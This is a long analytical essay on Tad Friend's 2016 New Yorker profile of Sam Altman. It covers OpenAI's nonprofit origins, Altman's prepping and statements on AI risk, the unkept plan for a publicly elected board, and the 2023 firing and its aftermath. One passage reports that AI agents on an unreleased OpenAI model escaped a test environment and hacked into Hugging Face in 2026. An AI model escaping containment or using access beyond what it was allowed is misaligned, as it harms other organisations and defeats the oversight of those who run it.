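# Tad Friend's 2016 New Yorker Profile of Sam Altman, in Hindsight

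## The profile and the OpenAI it described

In October 2016 *The New Yorker* published a long profile of Sam Altman by Tad Friend. Altman was 31 and ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches new technology companies. He was also co-chairman of OpenAI, a ten-month-old nonprofit research laboratory with about 40 employees. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and moved its business into a for-profit company, with Altman as chief executive. People have since gone back to the profile to learn what he thought and what he undertook before any of that, and have reached very different conclusions. How much they can conclude from it depends partly on what kind of article it was and partly on what OpenAI was like while Friend was reporting.

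### Altman and Y Combinator

Y Combinator is an accelerator. *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* (Lashinsky, 2016), a Fortune article, explains that it takes in start-ups in classes, or "batches," and puts them through a program in which they compete for money from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. Y Combinator also invests a small sum of its own in each start-up.

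According to the short biography in Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), Altman was in the program's first batch, in the summer of 2005, as a co-founder of Loopt, which Green Dot bought in 2012. He had also invested his own money in companies from the program, including the payments firm Stripe, and he became a part-time partner in 2011, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet Y Combinator's Bold Whiz Kid Boss*.

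Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and had led it until then, handed it to Altman in February 2014. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) explained that starting a company was becoming a normal thing to do, that Y Combinator would have to grow in proportion, and that he did not think he was the right person to expand it. He had spent more than a year recruiting Altman, whom he called "fearsomely effective" and "fundamentally benevolent." In 2009 he had already named Altman one of the five most interesting start-up founders of the previous thirty years, along with Steve Jobs, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Lashinsky called Altman a "modestly successful entrepreneur," which fits the history of Loopt better. In 2016 Altman mattered mainly because he ran Y Combinator and so many young companies passed through it.

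### Friend and his article

Friend has been a staff writer at *The New Yorker* since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California." A biographical note from Dartmouth lists his profiles of Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and Altman. In The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker*, he said that he may spend four or five months reporting a long piece and another month writing it. He warns his subjects that he will be around a lot, because people relax their guard a little once he has been around long enough. He most likes to write about a person at the center of an activity that is itself at the center of a larger world. His example was the Andreessen profile, in which the man, the business of venture capital and the culture of Silicon Valley were nested like Russian dolls.

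Speaking about his work in general, Friend also described "source remorse" in that interview. This is the magazine's name for complaints from people who regret seeing a remark in print, even though they admit making it and the checkers have confirmed it. That is a good reason to trust the quotations in the Altman profile. He also said that he throws out far more material than he keeps, and that he once cut a scene he was happy with because it did not suit the flow of the story. So the absence of a view from the article does not show that Altman never expressed it.

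The profile was online by 3 October 2016, when Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help* (2016) reported on it. The New Yorker ran it in the print issue dated 10 October, where it filled 13 pages. Its title was "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online and "Adding a Zero" in print.

Most of the profile was about Y Combinator. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, happened upon it again in March 2023 and was struck this time by the passages on OpenAI. He still described it as a piece that "largely focuses" on Y Combinator, with OpenAI coming up "quite a bit" (Gruber, 2023). Altman also talked about racing cars, flying rented planes, and the supplies he kept in case civilization collapsed, and he proposed paying everyone a stipend once robots did all the work. His mother talked about his headaches. With so much else to cover, the profile is a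 poor source for a full account of OpenAI.

### OpenAI in its first year

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, during a machine-learning conference in Montreal. OpenAI (2015) named Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman, who had held the same post at Stripe, as chief technology officer. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding group, among them Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and both had other jobs. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), an interview that came out a few weeks before the profile, Musk told Altman that he spent about half a day at OpenAI most weeks.

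OpenAI developed in close association with Y Combinator, which partly explains its place in Friend's article. In an interview for *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), Karpathy said that Altman had recently opened an umbrella organization called YC Research and that OpenAI was, or would become, one of its labs. Three weeks before the launch, Altman was still calling the project "YC AI" in an email to Musk. He proposed a Delaware nonprofit, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board and two outsiders whom the board would elect.

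Musk answered within the hour. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he wrote that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong reason to pick emails that embarrassed him. Still, the emails date from November 2015 and show that one of the two co-chairs doubted the nonprofit form before the public had heard of OpenAI.

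The OpenAI that Friend described was a small laboratory with much less money than its announcement suggested. According to the announcement, Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, another post from the quarrel with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk said they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. By March 2024 the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* puts Musk's share at $38 million.

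### Why a nonprofit

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. Brockman and Sutskever argued for this form in the announcement. They wrote that AI systems were still narrow but in the extreme case would match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that nobody could predict when. Such a system might bring enormous benefits, or do enormous damage if someone built or used it badly. It would therefore be important, when the time came, to have a leading laboratory that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest," and a laboratory with no duty to earn a return could do that more easily. OpenAI's researchers would publish their work, and the organization would share any patents with the world.

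The announcement's sentence about distributing AI now exists in two versions. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reprinted the announcement on launch day as *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015). In that copy, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends at "as possible," so anyone who quotes that version will make the founders sound more careless about distribution than they were.

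In conversation, the founders dwelt on the worry that a single company might end up controlling the technology, which the announcement had only hinted at. Karpathy told Fan that a very small number of research labs and large companies, including Google, were hiring many of the researchers who did groundbreaking work. He said that if AI one day became dangerous, or if people used it dangerously, it wasn't clear that anyone should want a big for-profit company to have a huge lead. He called this "primarily an issue of incentives." Musk was blunter, telling Altman in September 2016 that he thought it very dangerous for one company or a small set of people to control advanced AI, partly because of what they might do with it and partly because a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal it. He said OpenAI's purpose was to spread the technology out.

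In 2015 OpenAI treated openness as a default but already foresaw exceptions. If powerful AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, giving it to everyone puts it in the wrong hands too. Fan raised this with Karpathy, asking what would happen if OpenAI found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Karpathy compared the case to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists had just held a conference to discuss, and said that OpenAI would have to talk about it. He said the laboratory was not obliged to share everything, and in that sense its name was "a misnomer." He added that it was not then actively working on AI safety and that a lot of the research it had in mind looked conventional. OpenAI went further on a later mission page, from a time when it had 60 staff. There it said it aimed to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which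 it means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and that it expected in the long run to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private.

The other difficulty was that the founders objected to a small group controlling AI but were a small group themselves. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, reported his Fortune colleague Stacey Higginbotham's complaint that the project had plenty of "tech big shots" and no policymakers or consumer advocates. When Fan asked whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper, Karpathy called it a "lesser evil" but conceded that it was still bad. Altman evidently took the objection seriously by the following year, since he told Friend about plans for a governance board that much of the world would help elect.

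When the profile appeared, nobody at OpenAI had publicly confronted the cost of AGI. OpenAI says it realized only in early 2017, a few months later, that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than its founders thought they could raise as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. Musk later sued, arguing that the change violated the nonprofit structure on which OpenAI was founded in 2015. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that a jury in Oakland rejected his claims in May 2026 after three weeks of testimony. The jurors found that he had filed too late, and the judge adopted their finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had violated that structure.

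### How people read the profile in 2016

The first reports on the article had little to do with OpenAI. Business Insider reported on a passage about Silicon Valley's interest in the idea that reality is a computer simulation. In that passage, Friend wrote that two unnamed technology billionaires were paying scientists to find a way out of the simulation.

In his newsletter column of 18 October, Lashinsky admired the profile but found Altman exasperating. He took about two weeks to finish the piece, which he called dense, ambitious and "a delightful read." He recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand Silicon Valley, though he thought it "maddening" to spend so many words on a socially awkward futurist of 31. He wrote that Altman's ideas, delivered "without a trace of irony," made Silicon Valley both fascinating and tedious. His example was the stipend, which Altman hoped would free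 the one person in a million who could create the next Apple. The column mentioned AI only briefly, half-jokingly describing Altman as a warrior for the human race against it. Lashinsky was no more alarmed than he had been at OpenAI's launch, when he put AI on "the very long list" of his worries and called it a supremely entertaining topic.

The San Francisco news site SFist was ruder, presenting Altman as "a slightly stilted savant" who foresaw an AI apocalypse beyond the profits of his start-ups. It quoted his survival preparations at length and found OpenAI's mission vague. In its view, Altman and Musk were paying themselves a backhanded compliment by supposing that their power and responsibility were so great that the fate of the world might depend on what they built. The joke relied on that idea being absurd, and it could easily seem so when OpenAI had about 40 employees and no product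 that the public used.

Neither Lashinsky nor SFist mentioned the elected governance board, though later critics quoted a passage about it more than once. Interest in the OpenAI passages came after ChatGPT. In his May 2024 essay *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*, Gary Marcus treated the profile as a record of promises and counted the board among those Altman had not kept. Elizabeth Weil and Jeannette Cooperman used the profile as a guide to Altman's beliefs and character. Weil contrasted his bluntness in 2016 with his later polish in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), and Cooperman asked why an optimist would stockpile gas masks in *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* (2025). Gruber read the passages about AI as forecasts, and in March 2023 he thought OpenAI's chatbot had already fulfilled one of them by passing the Turing test, which requires a machine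 to convince people that it is human.

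## Altman's survivalist remarks and whether he believed AI was dangerous

Writers who wanted to show that Altman feared AI have often cited the profile's short passage about his survival supplies, of which AI is only a small part.

### What he told the founders

SFist reprinted most of the passage in October 2016. Altman was telling a group of start-up founders, whom Friend calls "the Shypmates," that he liked racing cars and rented planes, and he added "one odd one—I prep for survival." The founders looked bewildered, so he explained that when his friends got drunk, they talked about the ways the world would end. Five years earlier, a Dutch laboratory had modified the H5N1 bird flu to make it extremely contagious, and after that, he said, the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years was "nonzero." The other popular scenarios were "A.I. that attacks us" and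 "nations fighting with nukes over scarce resources."

Altman said that he tried not to think about it too much, but that he had guns, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics, potassium iodide, Israeli military gas masks, and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. Friend added that if a pandemic came, Altman's backup plan was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

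The virus scenario came with a history, a rough probability and an escape plan, while the AI scenario was described in only four words. Nothing on the list of supplies is specific to AI. Potassium iodide keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, so it is a precaution against nuclear war or a reactor accident, and most of the rest would be useful in any long breakdown of society.

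Altman's survivalist remarks fit what he had published the year before. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He also wrote that other threats were "more certain to happen," such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. He thought such a virus was unlikely to kill everyone, whereas machine intelligence might. Someone who held those views would worry more about AI but still buy supplies to prepare for a virus.

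### How the story changed in the retelling

SFist had already opened its article with an apocalypse "caused by artificial intelligence" and left the virus for the long quotation further down. Most of the other changes came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and reporters needed to explain who he was. The Canadian site The Deep Dive ran *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks*. The rest of the headline gave a possible AI takeover as the reason, but in the article the site quoted all three scenarios in their original order and joked that Silicon Valley had seen Covid-19 coming.

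In the Fortune article *Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, Hagy (2023) reduced Altman's three scenarios to two: viruses and "AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over scarce resources." Altman had not said that AI would cause the war, and Hagy left out the nuclear weapons he had mentioned. In *You Should Be Terrified of What's Happening With AI*, Jill Filipovic (2023) left out both the virus and the war. She wrote that Altman had a full prepper setup "in case the robots take over," and listed the land, the guns and the gas masks.

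In 2025, Cooperman repeated the full list but presented it as current. While describing Altman's enthusiasm for a book whose thesis is that all evils are failures of knowledge, she asked why, if he really believed this, "is he stockpiling" those things "in his prepper house." The list was nine years old by then, and Altman had mentioned land in Big Sur, not a house.

These writers did not make up the supplies, but they shifted the reason for them toward AI. The shift was predictable, because by 2023 readers knew Altman for AI and had little reason to connect him with bird flu.

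### What he has said about prepping since

Filipovic added that, according to Altman, none of it would help if AI became too powerful. She gave no source, but he had said so at least twice that year. The likelier source is a Wall Street Journal event in October 2023, which Business Insider reported on. Joanna Stern of the Journal asked Altman whether he was so worried about developments in AI that he had a bunker. He said he had "structures," which he did not explain, but would not call them a bunker. He also said that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong" and called the question ridiculous.

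He had said more to TIME's Edward Felsenthal in May. "If AGI goes wrong, no bunker's going to help anyone," he said, and he complained that people had caricatured his prepping. He called survivalism "an interesting hobby" on which he spent no serious time or effort. He had already mentioned it in 2016 as the odd item in a list of hobbies, so this was less of a retreat than it may look. But it fits awkwardly with what he later told the comedian Theo Von. Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'* reported that in the summer of 2025 he told Von about "underground concrete, heavy reinforcement basements" at his home. He again declined to call them a bunker, and Von told him that they were one. This time they were discussing the threat of war.

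If supplies are useless against AI, owning them is poor evidence of what the owner thinks about AI. Two people who fear pandemics and nuclear war would buy the same antibiotics and potassium iodide even if one was sure AI would never hurt anybody and the other expected it to kill everyone. Cooperman's inference also fails, because people can prepare for a disaster without expecting it, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. Altman described himself to TIME as "very optimistic and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point."

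A shelter could still make sense for someone who expected AI to cause trouble short of extinction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology and that the scientists would need protection from the people who wanted it. Altman may have had a similar reason, but he didn't give it in 2016, and he told TIME that a bunker was irrelevant to the risk from AGI.

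Altman spent money preparing for disasters that he thought merely possible, so it would be in character for him to take a remote danger from AI seriously too. But the supplies are weak evidence that he was sincere, because gas masks cost little for a rich man and he was open about having them. His public statements about AI are much better evidence.

### The case that he meant it

*Machine intelligence, part 1* came out months before OpenAI existed. In it, Altman wrote that a system that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes out humanity while pursuing some other goal was a more likely danger than a malevolent machine. The phrase "A.I. that attacks us" in the 2016 profile sounds more like his friends' version of the danger than his own.

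In June 2015, Altman told an audience at an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records this line. It also records him saying that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The remark about the end of the world was at least half a joke, so the blog post, which he wrote to persuade readers, deserves more weight.

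After ChatGPT gave OpenAI a product to sell, Altman kept warning that AI might kill everyone, which most chief executives would not say about their own product. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reports that in January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us." In May he gave TIME three conditions that would justify slowing down: models improving in ways that OpenAI did not fully understand, significant disruption to society, or too little progress on alignment (making AI do what people intend) for the abilities expected of the next model. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Fortune (2023) reported that the statement put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, the same three dangers his friends had discussed when drunk.

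### The case that fear was useful

Altman had to persuade recruits as well as customers. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses and quotes at length Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker that spring. Mowshowitz argues that the idea of being the good guys was a key selling point, perhaps the main one, in recruiting OpenAI's first staff, including Sutskever. Programmers took large pay cuts to join. The appeal depended on AI being dangerous, since otherwise it would hardly have mattered whether good people built it.

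OpenAI's later treatment of its "superalignment" team is harder to explain away. In 2023 the company announced the team, which would work on controlling AI much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%. Jan Leike, who led it with Sutskever, called it "a pretty effective retention tool." An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded that alignment remains one of the company's largest research programs and among those with the most computing power. That may well be true in 2026, but it does not explain why the team reportedly received so much less than it was promised in 2023.

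Altman's tone had also softened. In February 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'very subtle societal misalignments' with AI* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that such misalignments kept him up at night. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was "past the event horizon" and close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be." Farrow and Marantz observe that the essay still called alignment unsolved but likened the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that all would be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine." That October, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover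 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

By the time Farrow and Marantz interviewed him, Altman was saying, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." He insisted that safety was still a priority and, when pressed for specifics, offered "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed not to know the term and said, "That's not, like, a thing."

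By the view Altman published in 2015, he should have been most frightened as superintelligence approached. Instead, he became calmer during the years when OpenAI was seeking vast investment and turning its business into a for-profit company. One innocent explanation is that he had watched several generations of models do less harm than he had feared. He told Axios, for *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that things had "gone better than people thought." Evidence like that does change people's minds, though the change may also have suited him.

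Mowshowitz takes a position between the two accounts. He writes that Altman played the risks up or down depending on which was useful, but he also thinks Altman was candid "for longer than was efficient for the business," and so wasn't always acting out of self-interest. He isn't sure of this, because Altman could have been following his incentives all along if keeping employees mattered enough. Mowshowitz's view seems about right, though the blog post from before OpenAI makes it hard to believe that Altman's original fear was only a recruiting pitch.

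### The warnings of 2026

Mowshowitz wrote this before the summer, when AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman's message did not change immediately. In August, on David Senra's podcast, he criticized the industry for dwelling on extinction and lost jobs instead of benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. Within days, ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported on a TIME interview in which he put safety ahead of momentum. In early September, he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that he didn't want to "go too doomer."

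Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman on 11 September. Three days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He called a 10% risk unacceptable and, according to Shontell's later magazine article, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), insisted that OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. These remarks show what risk he would refuse to take, but not how large he thinks the risk is.

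Altman was more definite about slowing down. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, quotes him as doubting that the industry could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on monitoring models. In the published transcript, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this. In October he told a Politico podcast that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, but not catastrophic risks. A few days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other AI executives had signed an agreement at the White House to establish voluntary standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, notes that the agreement fell short of the proposal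 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a regulator with power to block the release of a model.

Altman's support for slowing down is the best recent evidence that his fear is real, because OpenAI gave things up for it. The company paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman put off selling shares to the public until 2027, calling the moment ill-timed. But caution had also become good for business again, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company and Altman wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company," as he told the journalist Alex Heath. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further that month, saying that AI leaders who spread doomsday stories must have "ulterior reasons," according to a headline in Fortune. He didn't show that anyone had acted on such reasons, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.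 In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh (2026) proposed a fairer test, whether a warning leads a company to do anything differently. OpenAI passed that test in 2026, but it did so after an accident that would have forced almost any company to change course.

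## Who was to govern OpenAI: the elected board Altman described and the board that fired him

Altman told Friend in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. If he weren't involved, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, reprinted the remark about the board in May 2024 and called it a "key promise" that Altman had not kept. On 28 May OpenAI announced a new safety committee that included Altman. Marcus's *Sam Altman, then and now* presented the announcement alongside the 2016 quotation and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world".

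### A plan or a promise

Marcus is right that the public never elected anyone to a board at OpenAI, but "promise" is his word, while Altman said "planning." In the passage Marcus quotes, Altman gave no date and did not say who would vote or whether the new body would replace the directors or only advise them.

In a June 2016 statement of technical goals signed by Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI (2016) had already said that it was working to "solidify" its governance structure and would share its thoughts later that year. Anyone who had read that could reasonably take Altman's October remark as a first look at the result.

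In private, the founders had been planning something much smaller. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that the two of them govern the laboratory with Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world," and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By November Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

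The bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Tax filings for that year list three directors: Altman, Musk and an OpenAI employee named Chris Clark. Altman was therefore one of three people who could choose their own successors. Brockman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity Open Philanthropy, had joined by 2017. The Economist wrote that the board was "answerable only to itself" throughout, as it grew to eight members and then shrank to six.

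Marcus also described the promise more loosely than Altman had, writing that outsiders were to "play an important role" in governance. For a while they did, since half the directors in 2023 neither worked for OpenAI nor had founded it, but the public had not chosen them. OpenAI announced a plan for elections and never carried it out, which is a fair complaint against Altman, though a less serious one than breaking a promise.

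### Public input without a vote

OpenAI came closest to the 2016 idea in May 2023, when its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applicants applied. The winning projects included video deliberation and crowdsourced audits of AI models. VentureBeat reported that many teams found that public opinion could change from day to day, and that digital and cultural divides made it hard to reach the right people. According to Rappler, 85% of one team's participants supported a clause calling for regular policy updates, but few people would object to such a clause.

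OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. By August 2025, according to *Collective alignment* (2025), the company was looking for gaps between the public's views and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

All of this concerned how the models behave, and OpenAI decided what to do with the answers. Nobody who took part could remove a director or stop a release. When OpenAI included mechanisms for public input in its policy proposals in April 2026, Mowshowitz replied that the public already had plenty of ways to give input and "they just get ignored." He also doubted that the public could give wise advice on many of these subjects, an objection that applies to Altman's original plan too.

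### How investors came in

In 2017 the founders argued at length about who should control OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, they and Musk had agreed that summer that it needed a for-profit company to pay for computing. In September Musk outlined a board of 12 people, or more likely 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world." He would appoint four directors, and shareholders would elect three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other seats would go to new lead investors and to independent members whom nearly all existing directors approved. He set aside no seats for the public.

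Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control," though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever replied that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. In the same email they told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. Musk broke off the talks that day, and Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A year after the profile, the founders were clearly still troubled by Altman's question about who gets to decide, but they were trying to answer it by balancing power among themselves.

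OpenAI created the capped-profit company in March 2019. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that it would let them raise more capital for building safe AGI and distributing the benefits. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The investors got no seats on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company and would decide when it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's license covered only technology developed before that point. In an October 2022 draft reply to a complaint from Musk, Altman wrote that he had seen no other way to raise enough money and still "give the AGI to humanity," and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

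The nonprofit was weaker in practice than these terms suggest. According to Farrow and Marantz's investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Karnofsky voted against the new structure, objecting that it badly undervalued the nonprofit. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation, and the minutes recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining.

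Farrow and Marantz also describe a dispute over a clause in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another project that was close to AGI and help it instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, wanted Altman to protect the clause in the deal with Microsoft. Just before the deal closed, Amodei discovered that it gave Microsoft the power to block mergers. The reporters write that Altman denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him, and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

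### The dismissal and return

By November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats, according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison summarized at the time. Willison also quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who explained that if Altman could force Toner out, he would have a temporary majority and could make it permanent by appointing friendly directors, starting with her replacement. Gwern was guessing at Altman's intentions, but the bylaws allowed such a takeover.

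On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board." *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a chronology of what followed. The board removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and on Sunday Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch, replaced her.

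Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone.

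Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board made up of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, though Altman later rejoined the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They lost because the staff could leave for jobs elsewhere. An elected board would have had some advantages. It could not have given its seats to people Altman found acceptable without another election, unless its rules allowed it to fill vacancies. It would also have had a strong reason to explain itself to its voters, whereas the real board hardly explained itself at all. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said there was "not a lot of transparency" and that this helped Altman win investors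 over.

But an elected board could not have stopped employees from resigning. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so elected directors would also have had to choose between giving in and governing a laboratory with almost no staff. The voters might not have supported the directors anyway. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and many of those users would probably have wanted Altman back. An elected board would also have needed some power over Microsoft, such as a contract that barred it from hiring OpenAI's staff.

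Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee of directors. That would make boards discuss safety regularly, but the committee would be as vulnerable to a walkout as the board that fired Altman. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks for outside review of Altman's decisions. A public regulator could provide that review and would be more likely to withstand the threat of a walkout, because employees could not escape regulation by moving to Microsoft.

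### What Farrow and Marantz found

In April 2026, after more than a year of reporting and interviews with over a hundred people, Farrow and Marantz published the fullest account of why the board acted. They learned that Sutskever had compiled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. Memos by Sutskever and Amodei together describe "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations," according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). The allegations include that Altman offered the same job to two people and misrepresented safety requirements. Both reporters said there was no smoking gun.

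Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this, and McCauley heard about it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting. A board that depends on the chief executive for information, whether elected or not, can't supervise him if he leaves out things like that.

Altman disputed some of the reporters' findings and said he could not remember others. People on a call after the dismissal told the reporters that when the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." He does not recall saying it. He said that some of the trouble came from his wish to please people, and that he had changed some of his positions because circumstances changed. Farrow found these explanations fairly sincere and thought the harshest descriptions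 of Altman went too far.

Several of Altman's accusers now run competing companies, which is a reason to treat their claims with caution. But Sutskever compiled his evidence while he was still a director, and Amodei's notes describe disputes from his time at OpenAI. The reporters also investigated rumors that Altman's rivals were spreading about his private life and found nothing to support them, so they did not accept his rivals' claims uncritically.

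The inquiry that followed Altman's return ended without a published report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined afterward had received an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie." Some board members told the reporters that another investigation might be necessary.

### The recapitalization and Musk's lawsuit

The October 2025 recapitalization turned the business into a for-profit company and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of it. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it has more formal power than an ordinary shareholder with that stake. But all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people meant to supervise that board are mostly its members. Mowshowitz complains that investors received the profits above the old cap "in exchange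 for nothing."

The OpenAI Foundation has also awarded grants to 208 community organizations in the United States, the first from a $50 million fund, and has committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It says the fund reflects a belief that communities should shape AI, but a grant does not give them a vote in how OpenAI is governed.

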